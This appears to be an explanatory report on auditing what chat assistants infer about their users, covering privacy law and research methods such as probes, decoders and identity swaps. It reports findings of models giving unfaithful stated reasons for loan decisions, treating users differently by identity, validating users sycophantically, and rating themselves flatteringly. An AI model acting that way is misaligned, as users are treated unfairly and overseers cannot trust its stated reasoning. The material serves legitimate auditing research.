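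The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation written by the model afterwards is not enough, although that would be the easiest one for a chat assistant to give. The suggestion about different data is more useful because an auditor can test it with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one detail. The judgment gives people a right to an explanation of the decision, but no general right to a reasonable decision.

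### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal would let people request their data only for data protection purposes and would make automated decisions easier. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would also have narrowed the definition of personal data.

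The member states resisted. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first compromise for removing several of the most dangerous changes, but still called for the whole package to be dropped. In June the member states were working from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which let a controller treat a request for data as excessive if the controller could demonstrate an abusive intention. It also allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. Its exception for sensitive data left over in AI systems did not cover what people tell a system in use, so it would not have applied to Alice's fever.

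On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on a position that keeps the existing definition of personal data (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should have its own position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, so the GDPR's existing rules on access and automated decisions still apply in December 2026.

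### Credit reports, California and unfair practices

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that supply information about people for decisions on credit, jobs, insurance, housing and the like. These companies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The duty concerns the procedure, so the accuracy of a single report does not prove whether the company complied.

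The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved a very poor procedure for matching names. TransUnion, a credit bureau, offered businesses an alert if a customer's name appeared on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people after a car dealer refused to sell to him because of such an alert. TransUnion argued that the alert was accurate because it said only "potential match". The Court thought that labeling someone a potential terrorist does much the same kind of harm as calling them a terrorist.

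On the accuracy claim, however, only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue in federal court. The majority compared the alerts in the other people's files to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. A false inference that stays inside a company's files may therefore violate the statute even though the person it describes cannot sue over it in federal court.

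California's Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, behavior, abilities and similar characteristics. Holder pointed out a weakness in the text, which limits certain rights to information that a business collected from the consumer, whereas a business makes inferences itself. In 2022 the state's attorney general settled part of the question, concluding in an official opinion that people may ask to see the inferences a business holds about them even if it generated them internally. The right to delete still refers to information collected from the consumer. A later amendment gave people a right to correct inaccurate information.

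California's privacy agency has also written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. A business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain the logic and the outcome on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to meet these requirements.

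General consumer law covers some of what more specific laws don't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and it isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2023 it used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy, and that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

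### An estimate that nobody stores

Legislators wrote most of these laws with files and scores in mind, so the laws cover temporary inferences unevenly. For example, an assistant might treat Alice as chronically ill for one answer, after which the estimate disappears with the activations that held it.

| Rule | Does it reach an unstored estimate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, general duties | Probably, if the user is identifiable | Automated use of personal data counts even without storage |
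| GDPR, access and correction | Rarely in practice | The operator has nothing left to show or correct |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Only if the estimate drives a significant decision | The rule depends on the effect on the person |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | The operator supplies no report to a lender, employer or insurer |
| California, access to inferences | Probably not | The business holds no inference and keeps no profile |
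| California, automated decisions | Only if the estimate drives a significant decision without human involvement | The rule depends on the kind of decision |
| FTC power over unfair practices | Yes, if it leads to substantial injury | The test concerns harm |

The first row is the least certain. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a pattern in a model's activations is "information" about a person before anyone reads it. Under *Nowak*, one can argue that it is, because an estimate that changes Alice's answer relates to her by its effect. The user also has to be identifiable. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite an imagined shopping cart that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it, without identifying her. An assistant that people can use without an account might also adapt to them without identifying them.

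More legal rules can apply to an inference once it is stored. If the assistant saves "user has a chronic illness" to Alice's profile, she can ask to see it under both European and Californian law and has at least an argument for correcting it. If the operator sold the profile to an insurer, the credit reporting rules could apply too. An auditor should therefore record whether an estimate lasts for one answer, one conversation or longer, though even a brief estimate can do a lot of harm if it leads to a bad answer at the wrong moment.

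### The five audit questions

No single law provides a complete standard for a chat assistant, but the laws and the courts' tests overlap enough for an auditor to draw five questions from them. An inference can satisfy only some of them.

1. Is the inference supported by evidence? Lord Wright's requirement of objective facts and the Strasbourg court's objective observer both lead here, as does Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand for an acceptable basis. The auditor needs a list of the facts the model had and a judgment, preferably from several people, of what those facts support. An experiment should then show that the estimate weakens when the auditor removes them.

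2. Is it reliable? Reasonable procedures for accuracy, Justice Kagan's hit rates and the third of Wachter and Mittelstadt's justifications all concern how often a method is right. The evidence is an error rate over many users whose real characteristics the auditor knows, with separate figures for different groups. If the model expresses confidence, the auditor also has to compare that confidence with how often it is right. One correct guess about Alice says almost nothing here.

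3. Is it relevant to the purpose? An estimate of Alice's health could be accurate and still have no place in an email asking for one day off. The auditor needs a specific statement of the task and a comparison of answers written with and without the inference. If the answer is no better with it, there is little reason to make it. Users may well expect assistants to profile them, but as Wachter and Mittelstadt point out, a practice can become normal without being justified. *Manhart*, the pension case, adds that a true and relevant statistic may still be an unlawful reason to treat someone worse.

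4. Does the model use it in proportion? Slight suspicion was enough for a brief roadside stop, and the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions depend on how seriously a decision affects someone. By the same logic, a weak estimate might justify a clarifying question or a gentler tone, but not a refusal. The evidence consists of the model's actions at different levels of confidence, the cost of each kind of mistake, and whether a milder response would have worked. Operators have an interest in the result, so somebody else should check their view of what is proportionate.

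5. Is it open to challenge? The user has to be able to find out about the inference, dispute it and get a different result if she is right. *Vavilov* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both require reasons that a person can examine, and the credit reporting law lets people dispute what is in their files. An auditor can test this directly by having a user correct the model and then watching later answers. If Alice writes that she only has a cold, the assistant should stop suggesting long-term arrangements at work, and it should not start again the next day because an old note is still in her profile.

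## Finding the inference from outside: asking the model and comparing its answers

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's activations, so they have to work out its inferences from messages and answers. They can ask the model what it assumes about the user, give it a request whose answer depends on the assumption, or change who the user appears to be and see whether the answer changes.

### Asking the model what it assumes

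Cheng and colleagues call a model's answers to such questions Verbalized Assumptions, and they ask in two ways. The open-ended version produced GPT-4o's three weighted descriptions of the person who ignored parking signs. These are hard to compare across thousands of messages, so the structured version asks for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions. Five come from psychologists' categories of support, such as emotional support and practical help. The other four cover whether the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model. When someone wrote that their boyfriend had deleted all photos of them, GPT-4o gave 0.85 for seeking emotional support and 0.8 for seeking validation.

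The researchers wanted to explain social sycophancy, the habit of affirming users who need an honest assessment. Higher scores for the assumption that the user wanted emotional support went with more validating answers (a rank correlation of 0.62), and higher scores for the assumption that the user was right went with readier acceptance of the user's view of the problem (0.47). The researchers also trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found. Strengthening assumptions such as "seeking emotional support" made the answers more validating, and strengthening "seeking information" made them less so. Contrary to prediction, strengthening "wants objectivity" made the answers more evasive.

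The stated assumptions are therefore related to behavior, but an auditor should be careful with them. When human annotators scored 90 of the messages, the largest models agreed with them only moderately (about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Asking can also change the behavior the auditor is trying to observe. Models that stated their assumptions before replying sometimes gave more sycophantic replies, so it is safer to ask in a copy of the conversation.

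It is also unclear whether the scores describe the model's own assumptions. A probe on the larger Llama model's activations could tell high scores from low ones nearly as well when the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini as when they came from Llama itself. The scores therefore seem to partly reflect what any capable reader would notice in the message. Cheng and colleagues say they have not shown that an assumption corresponds to a unique internal state, and that their probes may have picked up related features of the wording.

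### Can a model report its own assumptions?

A model's statement that Alice seems to be under pressure at work may reflect an estimate that shaped its earlier answer. It may also be a new description, generated from her email, of the sort of person who would write it, and the wording could be the same in either case.

One way to tell them apart is to change the model's internal state and check whether its report reflects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while asking Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate,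 would change if the internal state changed, and isn't worked out from the model's own earlier output. Some reports met these criteria, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more skeptical. They re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels computed from their own activations, a task that seems to require introspection, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. They also repeated the injection test on four open models, adding trials in which ordinary prompt text pushed the model toward a concept without any direct edit to the activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have detected that something was odd without identifying what it was.

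A conversation is full of cues about the person who wrote it, so a model's accurate description of the user proves very little about introspection. The obvious control is to ask another model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did roughly that in *Strangers to Themselves*, with 12 models and nine tests of behavior. They asked each model how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared its predictions with what it did. The average correlation was 0.04. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" raised it to 0.16. When the models could see the exact test questions, the correlation for self-predictions rose to 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behavior better, at 0.35.

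The correlation between self-report and behavior was −0.11 on the test closest to an audit of user inferences, which measures whether decisions vary with a person's demographic group. Models differ a lot on that test, so there were differences that accurate self-reports could have reflected. The self-reports were also flattering. For harmful behaviors, models' estimates of their own rates were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic AI agent. However, these were predictions about behavior in general, and a model might do better when asked about a conversation it has just had.

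Some evidence, however, suggests that models can sometimes report accurately on themselves. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models on a decision task that gave them hidden preferences. With enough training, the models began to report those preferences accurately, though nobody had trained them to. The models that reported accurately also used more similar internal computations for deciding and reporting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. Self-audits may still help sort one model's claims about a user, although Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, found them misleading for comparing models.

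Asking can also fail because the model declines to guess, even though it may still be assuming an answer. Choi and colleagues took real conversations and asked Llama models what gender they thought the user was. The 70-billion-parameter model matched the user's own survey answer 26% of the time in free-form replies and 6% in multiple choice. Both rates were far below the smaller model's, and below the 47% achieved by a decoder trained on revealed beliefs. They suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

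An auditor can just as easily make the opposite error and take a model's answer as proof that it had already made the inference. *DAIQ* (2025) asked 18 models for the demographics of people who had written neutral questions. Many models gave an answer, usually the socially dominant group, with a stereotyped rationale. That is a fault in itself, but it doesn't show that the models had assumed anything before being asked. Asking whether Alice has a chronic illness introduces the idea, so a "yes, possibly" is at best a reason to investigate further.

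### Revealed belief, step by step

Choi and colleagues avoid the direct question by making a request that the model can hardly answer without assuming something. "Where can I renew my driver's license?" is a good one for finding out which country the model takes the user to live in. The procedure goes like this:

1. Add the follow-up request to the end of the conversation and sample several answers, because the same model can answer differently each time. Choi and colleagues used two answers per prompt to build a large dataset and ten for real conversations.
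2. Show each answer to a judge, which is another language model. It chooses what the assistant was assuming from a list of possible values, with "none of the above" as an option.
3. Repeat the judge's question with the options in a different order, up to ten times, since the order can affect the choice. Record the probability the judge gives to every option instead of only its favorite.
4. Average these probabilities over all the orders and all the answers.
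5. Make the same request without the information about the user, and compare.

With N answers and m orders, the result for a value such as "Japan" is

p(Japan) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ qᵢⱼ(Japan),

where qᵢⱼ is the probability the judge gives after reading answer i with the options in order j. Suppose two answers send the user to a license office in Tokyo and a third says that it depends where you live. If the judge's average probabilities for Japan are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.04, the revealed belief in Japan is 0.66. That doesn't mean the model is 66% sure of anything. Two answers assumed Japan and one assumed nothing, and the average hides this, so the auditor should keep the separate answers.

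The last step guards against defaults, such as the models' tendency to place users in the United States. If the probability of "United States" is 0.70 without the conversation and 0.71 with it, the auditor has mostly measured that tendency. Choi and colleagues kept an example for their dataset only if the right value ranked first and exceeded its baseline by more than 0.01, which is a low threshold. The judge also needs checking. They used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the stronger models that reviewed its work sometimes found mistakes.

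A harder problem is that the follow-up request can itself create the belief. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always a woman. An auditor who used only this request would conclude that the models assume nearly every user is a woman. A baseline exposes this bias but doesn't remove it. If the story is about a woman whatever the user has said, it can't show what the model inferred from the conversation.

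For the real conversations, the team found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style biography box and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender in the smaller model. The team accepted a result only if both requests indicated the same gender. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, found a related problem in a pronoun task, where adding context that carried no information about gender considerably changed the models' choices.

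Writing a story in English usually requires choosing "he" or "she" for the protagonist, but Alice's request for a sick-leave email required no such choice. A follow-up may therefore reveal what the model would assume if it had to, which is not always what it assumed when it wrote the email. The best follow-ups make it easy for the model to assume nothing. If Alice asks for help planning next month and the assistant adds appointments with a specialist, the auditor learns more than from the response to "write my medical history", a request the model can hardly fulfill without inventing a history.

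### Changing the user and keeping the task

An auditor can keep the task the same and change the person, without looking for a particular assumption. Zhong and colleagues did this with 280 identities. They ran Claude in Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address in the model's context, and added a short memory file with a name and occupation. The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, celebrities from other fields, ordinary Americans, and "twins" with ordinary names but the same employers as the well-known AI people. Including the twins let them separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of an email address at a company such as Anthropic.

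The four tasks were unrelated to who was asking. In one, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would act that way. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded other responses from 1 to 10, and handled requests that might be harmful. Each task used the same roughly 100 items for every identity. The researchers averaged the results for each identity and subtracted the average for ordinary Americans, so a shift of zero means Claude treated that identity, on average, the same as ordinary Americans.

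With famous AI people, Claude was slightly less confident about its own choices. Its estimate of its chance of solving a problem also fell by 1.5 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points. It refused them about as often as it refused anyone else. The twins' results moved in the same directions but by less.

The effects for particular people were much larger than these averages. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. It was also 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of her borderline requests. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of such requests, and it gave substantive help 13 points less often. Nothing suggests that either of them sought special treatment. An auditor who reported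 only the average refusal rate would have missed these effects, because better treatment of some people can cancel out worse treatment of others.

Large shifts also turn up by chance when a study tests hundreds of people. Over 100 requests, an ordinary user's suspicion rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared each person's shift with the spread among ordinary users and corrected for the number of comparisons. Anyone who tries a dozen names and reports the most striking result should do the same.

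The comparison across 24 models covered only the dilemmas and the grading, and only five identities: Askell, plus two invented people who each appeared once with an Anthropic address and once with a Gmail address. Compared with the Gmail users, Askell got lower confidence from 22 of the 24 models, and for 16 of them the difference was statistically significant. No model shifted significantly the other way. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the general pattern held but the people with the largest shifts changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest and Askell came 45th, so a finding about one person in one model may not hold in another.

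Swapping is close to a reference test for influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines the influence of a piece of information by how the model answers without it. In that study, one extra answer written without the user's suggestion was usually enough to tell whether the suggestion had mattered. The method assumes that one can remove the item without changing the task, which is easy for an email address and much harder for a long conversation. Alice's fever, for example, is both a cue to her health and the reason for her email, so removing it would change the task. The number of extra answers needed also grows with the number of cues, especially if some of them matter only in combination.

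### Why written reasoning is a weak record

Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of the user would take far less work, but in the main Claude experiment fewer than 1% of the trials contained one. That share would be higher without the trials in which Claude wrote no reasoning. However, the researchers had chosen trials from the people with the largest shifts, where mentions were most expected, and they estimate from hand-checked examples in the study's readable traces that the judge searching the reasoning found about 98% of the mentions.

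The written reasoning may not mention the user because the effect doesn't depend on that reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues switched reasoning off and repeated the dilemmas, the shift for famous AI people remained at least 80% as large. They then tried invented employees of AI companies, described in the memory file as testing Claude for misaligned behavior. Claude mentioned the user far more often, in up to a quarter of responses for some identities, and switching reasoning off reduced the shift to 45% of its size. So written reasoning is a poor record of how the user's identity affects the answer unless the model works through that identity in words.

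A model can also give a respectable reason in place of the real one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications, changing one attribute at a time. Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, and the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected one version, but said good credit outweighed the ratio when it approved the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. These decisions were about applicants rather than users, but a chat assistant's reasoning could mislead in the same way.

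Models sometimes mention a person's attributes openly in their reasoning. When Arcuschin and colleagues reported no hidden bias, it was usually because the model had openly cited the attribute. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming problems along with details about the user, and references to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the reasoning. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed some of these references.

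A mention is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one is not. The number of mentions counted also depends on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods to decide whether models' reasoning acknowledged hints planted in the prompt, and found acknowledgment rates of 69.7% with one and 82.6% with the other. Questioning the model afterwards doesn't settle what influenced its answer either, because models don't acknowledge the influence of their own reasoning when asked about it, according to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026).

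### Which belief changed the answer

The three procedures answer different questions, and each can miss an inference that another would catch.

| Procedure | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open | How it can miss an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The model can draw this conclusion from the conversation | Whether it had done so before the question | The model declines to guess |
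| Revealed belief | Later answers fit a particular assumption | Whether the follow-up created it, and whether the original answer depended on it | No neutral follow-up exists for the attribute |
| Swapping the user | Something about the user changed the answer | Which assumption was responsible | Opposite shifts cancel out, or the effect appears only in other tasks |

Swapping the user gives the strongest evidence that the user affected the answer, but it gives the weakest evidence about why. Askell's name could suggest an expert, an Anthropic employee, a woman, or someone who is probably testing the model. The twins show that the employer accounts for only part of the effect, and the runs without reasoning suggest that stated expertise works differently from a recognized name. The other explanations have not been ruled out. The model may not be using a belief about the user at all, since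 the name could have appeared in training near a lot of text about AI systems doubting themselves.

The same goes for Alice. Suppose the assistant suggests long-term arrangements at work when she writes that she has a fever "again", but doesn't when the auditor deletes that word. The word affected the suggestion, but the model might have taken her to be chronically ill, often absent or worried about her job, any of which could explain the result. If deleting the word also changes the answers to follow-up requests about her health, but not those about her job, chronic illness becomes a more likely explanation. But the suggestion and the health answers might both have changed because of something else, such as a general impression that she is struggling. To rule that out, the auditor would have to change the model's estimate of her health without changing her words, which no message can do.

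## Reading the inference from the model's activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can change the model's estimate of Alice's health without changing her email, but first has to find that estimate in the activations. Most of this research uses open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download and inspect. It's unclear how much of it applies to the models behind the leading commercial assistants.

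### How to build a probe

A probe for the user's age takes four steps:

1. Collect conversations with users whose age group is known, for example child, adolescent, adult or older adult. One widely used set has 600.
2. Run the model on each conversation and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last word or word fragment. Many researchers first add an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", so that whatever the model has worked out about age is likely to be present at that point.
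3. Fit a linear classifier. For each age group k it learns a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it computes score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ, where h is the list of activations. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The group with the highest score is the probe's prediction.
4. Test the probe on conversations held back from the fitting, then repeat the process for other layers and compare.

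Testing the probe on new conversations matters because it has so many weights. With 4,096 activations per layer, a linear classifier can usually split 600 conversations perfectly into two groups even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training conversations isn't evidence that the probe has detected the model's inference.

### From role-played users to real ones

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. Few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, so the researchers had chatbots role-play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. They applied their "reading" probes after an unfinished sentence about the user, and these identified the right group 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. They applied their "control" probes at the end of the user's own message, and these were right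 91% to 96% of the time. An auditor should probably prefer the control probes, because a sentence about the user's age might lead the model to estimate an age when it otherwise would not have.

Researchers can also use a probe's weights to intervene on the model. They scale the weights for, say, low socioeconomic status and add them to the activations while the model writes. When Chen and colleagues did this, the model answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

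They also built a dashboard, TalkTuner, which shows the model's estimates of the user beside the chat and lets the user change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns the estimates were right 78% of the time on average, well below the figures for role-played users, and were less accurate for women. Participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control. A display like this would let Alice dispute an inference in the same conversation where it affects her, if the probes behind it read the model correctly.

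Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open models. Across 120 requests, changing the internal estimate had the same effect on the answers as telling the model about the user directly. As the researchers gradually raised the estimate of socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. They also deleted single words from a message and measured how the probe's output changed, which lets an auditor see which words an estimate depends on. Probes trained only on role-played users identified the gender of real Reddit commenters 89.5% of the time.

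Personal attributes seem much harder to read from conversations with assistants than from Reddit comments. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on real conversations and measured them by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every group equally and penalizes both missing a group's members and wrongly including others. The probes for Gemma beat simple guessing in the later layers for most attributes, but their scores generally stayed below 0.3. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the contrast with 94% accuracy is still striking. Role-played users may be too easy to classify, since a chatbot told to play a teenager will tend to talk like a caricature of one, and *How High Is 0.6?* matched the original probes using the wording alone.

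### What the label teaches the probe

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) raises a related objection. Role-played users mostly reveal who they are through stereotypes, so these conversations can't separate a model's response to identity from its response to stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead trained probes on one-line introductions in which the user either named a group ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no such detail. They also gave the probe an extra category, "no information". A probe without that category has to put everyone in some group, so it would report an age for Alice even if the model had not estimated one.

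The researchers then applied the probes to scripted conversations in which the user never named a group. When the topics were neutral, such as bread or watching movies, the probe for Gemma predicted an Asian user 7.4% of the time. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup, it did so 98.8% of the time. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the age probe drifted toward "child" even in neutral conversations. The models may treat unknown users as children, or the probe, which was trained on one-line introductions, may be inaccurate on longer conversations.

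The labels used to train a probe determine what it learns to detect. Suppose a woman asks how to rebuild an engine and the model answers as if she were a man. Her phrasing may still leave some trace in the activations that is more common among women. A probe trained on users' true gender learns to detect that trace because doing so makes it more accurate. The probe would then output "woman", and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had inferred her gender correctly. For an audit, the label should be what the model takes the user to be, which the auditor can get from the model's answers to follow-up requests. Training on users' true attributes is still common, presumably because a survey can supply them, while finding out what the model inferred takes much more work.

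### A decoder that answers questions

Choi and colleagues at Transluce did that work on a large scale. They used a method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trains a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a row of question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers replace the activations of the question marks in that row with activations from the original conversation.

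The training examples cover 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. In one example, hidden instructions tell the model that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. Filtering by revealed belief removed about four fifths of the examples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and three quarters for the 70-billion-parameter one, leaving 78,964 and 109,514 examples. The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't copy the hidden instructions. The researchers also trained versions without six of the attributes, including gender and age, to test whether the decoder could handle attributes it had never trained on.

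The team then tested whether the decoder's readings matched the model's revealed beliefs (consistency) and whether changing a reading also changed the model's answers (control). The hardest consistency test used the real conversations, from a collection called PRISM, and covered only gender in the smaller model. The decoder matched users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. A faithful decoder should match the model's belief more often than the truth, because the model is often wrong about its users. A linear probe trained on true gender predicted the model's belief less well, although it had trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder had not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which got activations from only five positions. The decoder also misread the model's belief for more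 than one user in four, even though the team had selected conversations in which the revealed belief was consistent.

One version of the decoder read a single middle layer and another read every layer, and they were about equally accurate. But in the control tests, when the researchers used the single-layer version to change the activations, its own reading moved to the new value while the model's answers changed much less. The version that read every layer changed both. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the readings would have missed this difference.

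Choi and colleagues also tested edits chosen without using the decoder. They found small sets of neurons that influence which country the model assigns to the user (14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea) and increased their activations. As the model's answers shifted toward France, the decoder's reading followed fairly closely, though it had never trained on such edits. This is better evidence than the first control test, in which the researchers had searched for changes that would move the decoder.

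It is hard to tell why a decoder gives a particular answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made this easier by restricting the decoder's input. At each position in the text, an encoder picks the 16 most active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. It identified gender and age about as well as an unrestricted decoder, though neither had been trained on those attributes. The auditor can then look up the concepts behind an answer. In one example, hidden instructions mentioned "male-pattern genetic predispositions", the user asked about hormonal imbalances, and the decoder answered "male". The relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis, which only partly explain the answer.

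### Descriptions nobody asked for

With probes and question-answering decoders, the auditor has to think of the attribute first. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being given a question. The method trains two language models together (Fraser-Taliente et al.). The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short passages of text, z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimizes the average squared error, ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖². The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

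That objective does not require the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, the team first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. As training continued, the descriptions became more informative and began to include traits of users, such as gender and occupation, that one could infer from the conversation.

Unprompted descriptions can reveal inferences that nobody thought to ask about. For the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian, the researchers doubt that they would have thought of the right question to put to a decoder. In five conversations where the model switched to five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned any others. An unprompted description is also better evidence than an answer, because a decoder asked whether the user is Russian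 can guess from the question. When the team trained decoders to answer questions, simple changes of wording shifted their scores by around 10% in either direction.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several neighboring positions. Deleting a true claim from a description also hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. An auditor needs statements about what the model takes the user to be, which are harder to check.

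Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the objective, because a sentence can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, the description "a nurse with a chronic illness writes to her supervisor" might lead the reconstructor close to the activation for Alice's email, because both involve illness and work. A good reconstruction wouldn't show that the model inferred that Alice was a nurse or chronically ill.

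An auditor can partly answer this by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words in a description of Claude planning a rhyme, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended roughly half the time. An auditor could similarly replace "chronically ill" with "has a cold" and see whether the suggestions about long-term arrangements disappear. If they remain, the result is hard to interpret, because the method often fails even when the description seems right.

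Training can reduce invented claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, and accuracy rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

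Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test similar to inference about a user. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B for the age group of blog authors and the native language of people who had written essays in English, using 32 phrasings of each question. With nearly every phrasing, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations at a few points in the text than when it read the text itself. So the activations held information that the model couldn't or didn't report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so descriptions have less to add if the aim is to learn about the author. But an auditor wants to know what the deployed assistant assumed, and a stronger model's guess can't show that.

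### Estimates that change during a conversation

Each of these readings covers one point in a conversation, and the model's estimate can change from one message to the next. Neplenbroek and colleagues took readings after the introduction and again one, three and six rounds later. When a user had named a group and then discussed neutral topics, the probes for Llama still read that group more than 90% of the time at the end. For the open model OLMo, the figure for age fell to 67%. Stereotyped topics could also override what a user had said. In some combinations of stated gender and stereotyped topics, the Llama probe read the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

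*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025) tested what happens when a different person takes over a conversation. It used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and a probe for age trained on the role-played conversations from Chen and colleagues. In each of 96 invented conversations, the first two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In half of the conversations, a user announced the change. In one, a child who had been asking about dinosaurs said it was bedtime and that his mother was taking over. In the other half, the new user took over without warning, so a child might ask about a pirate teddy bear and the next user might ask for an office memo.

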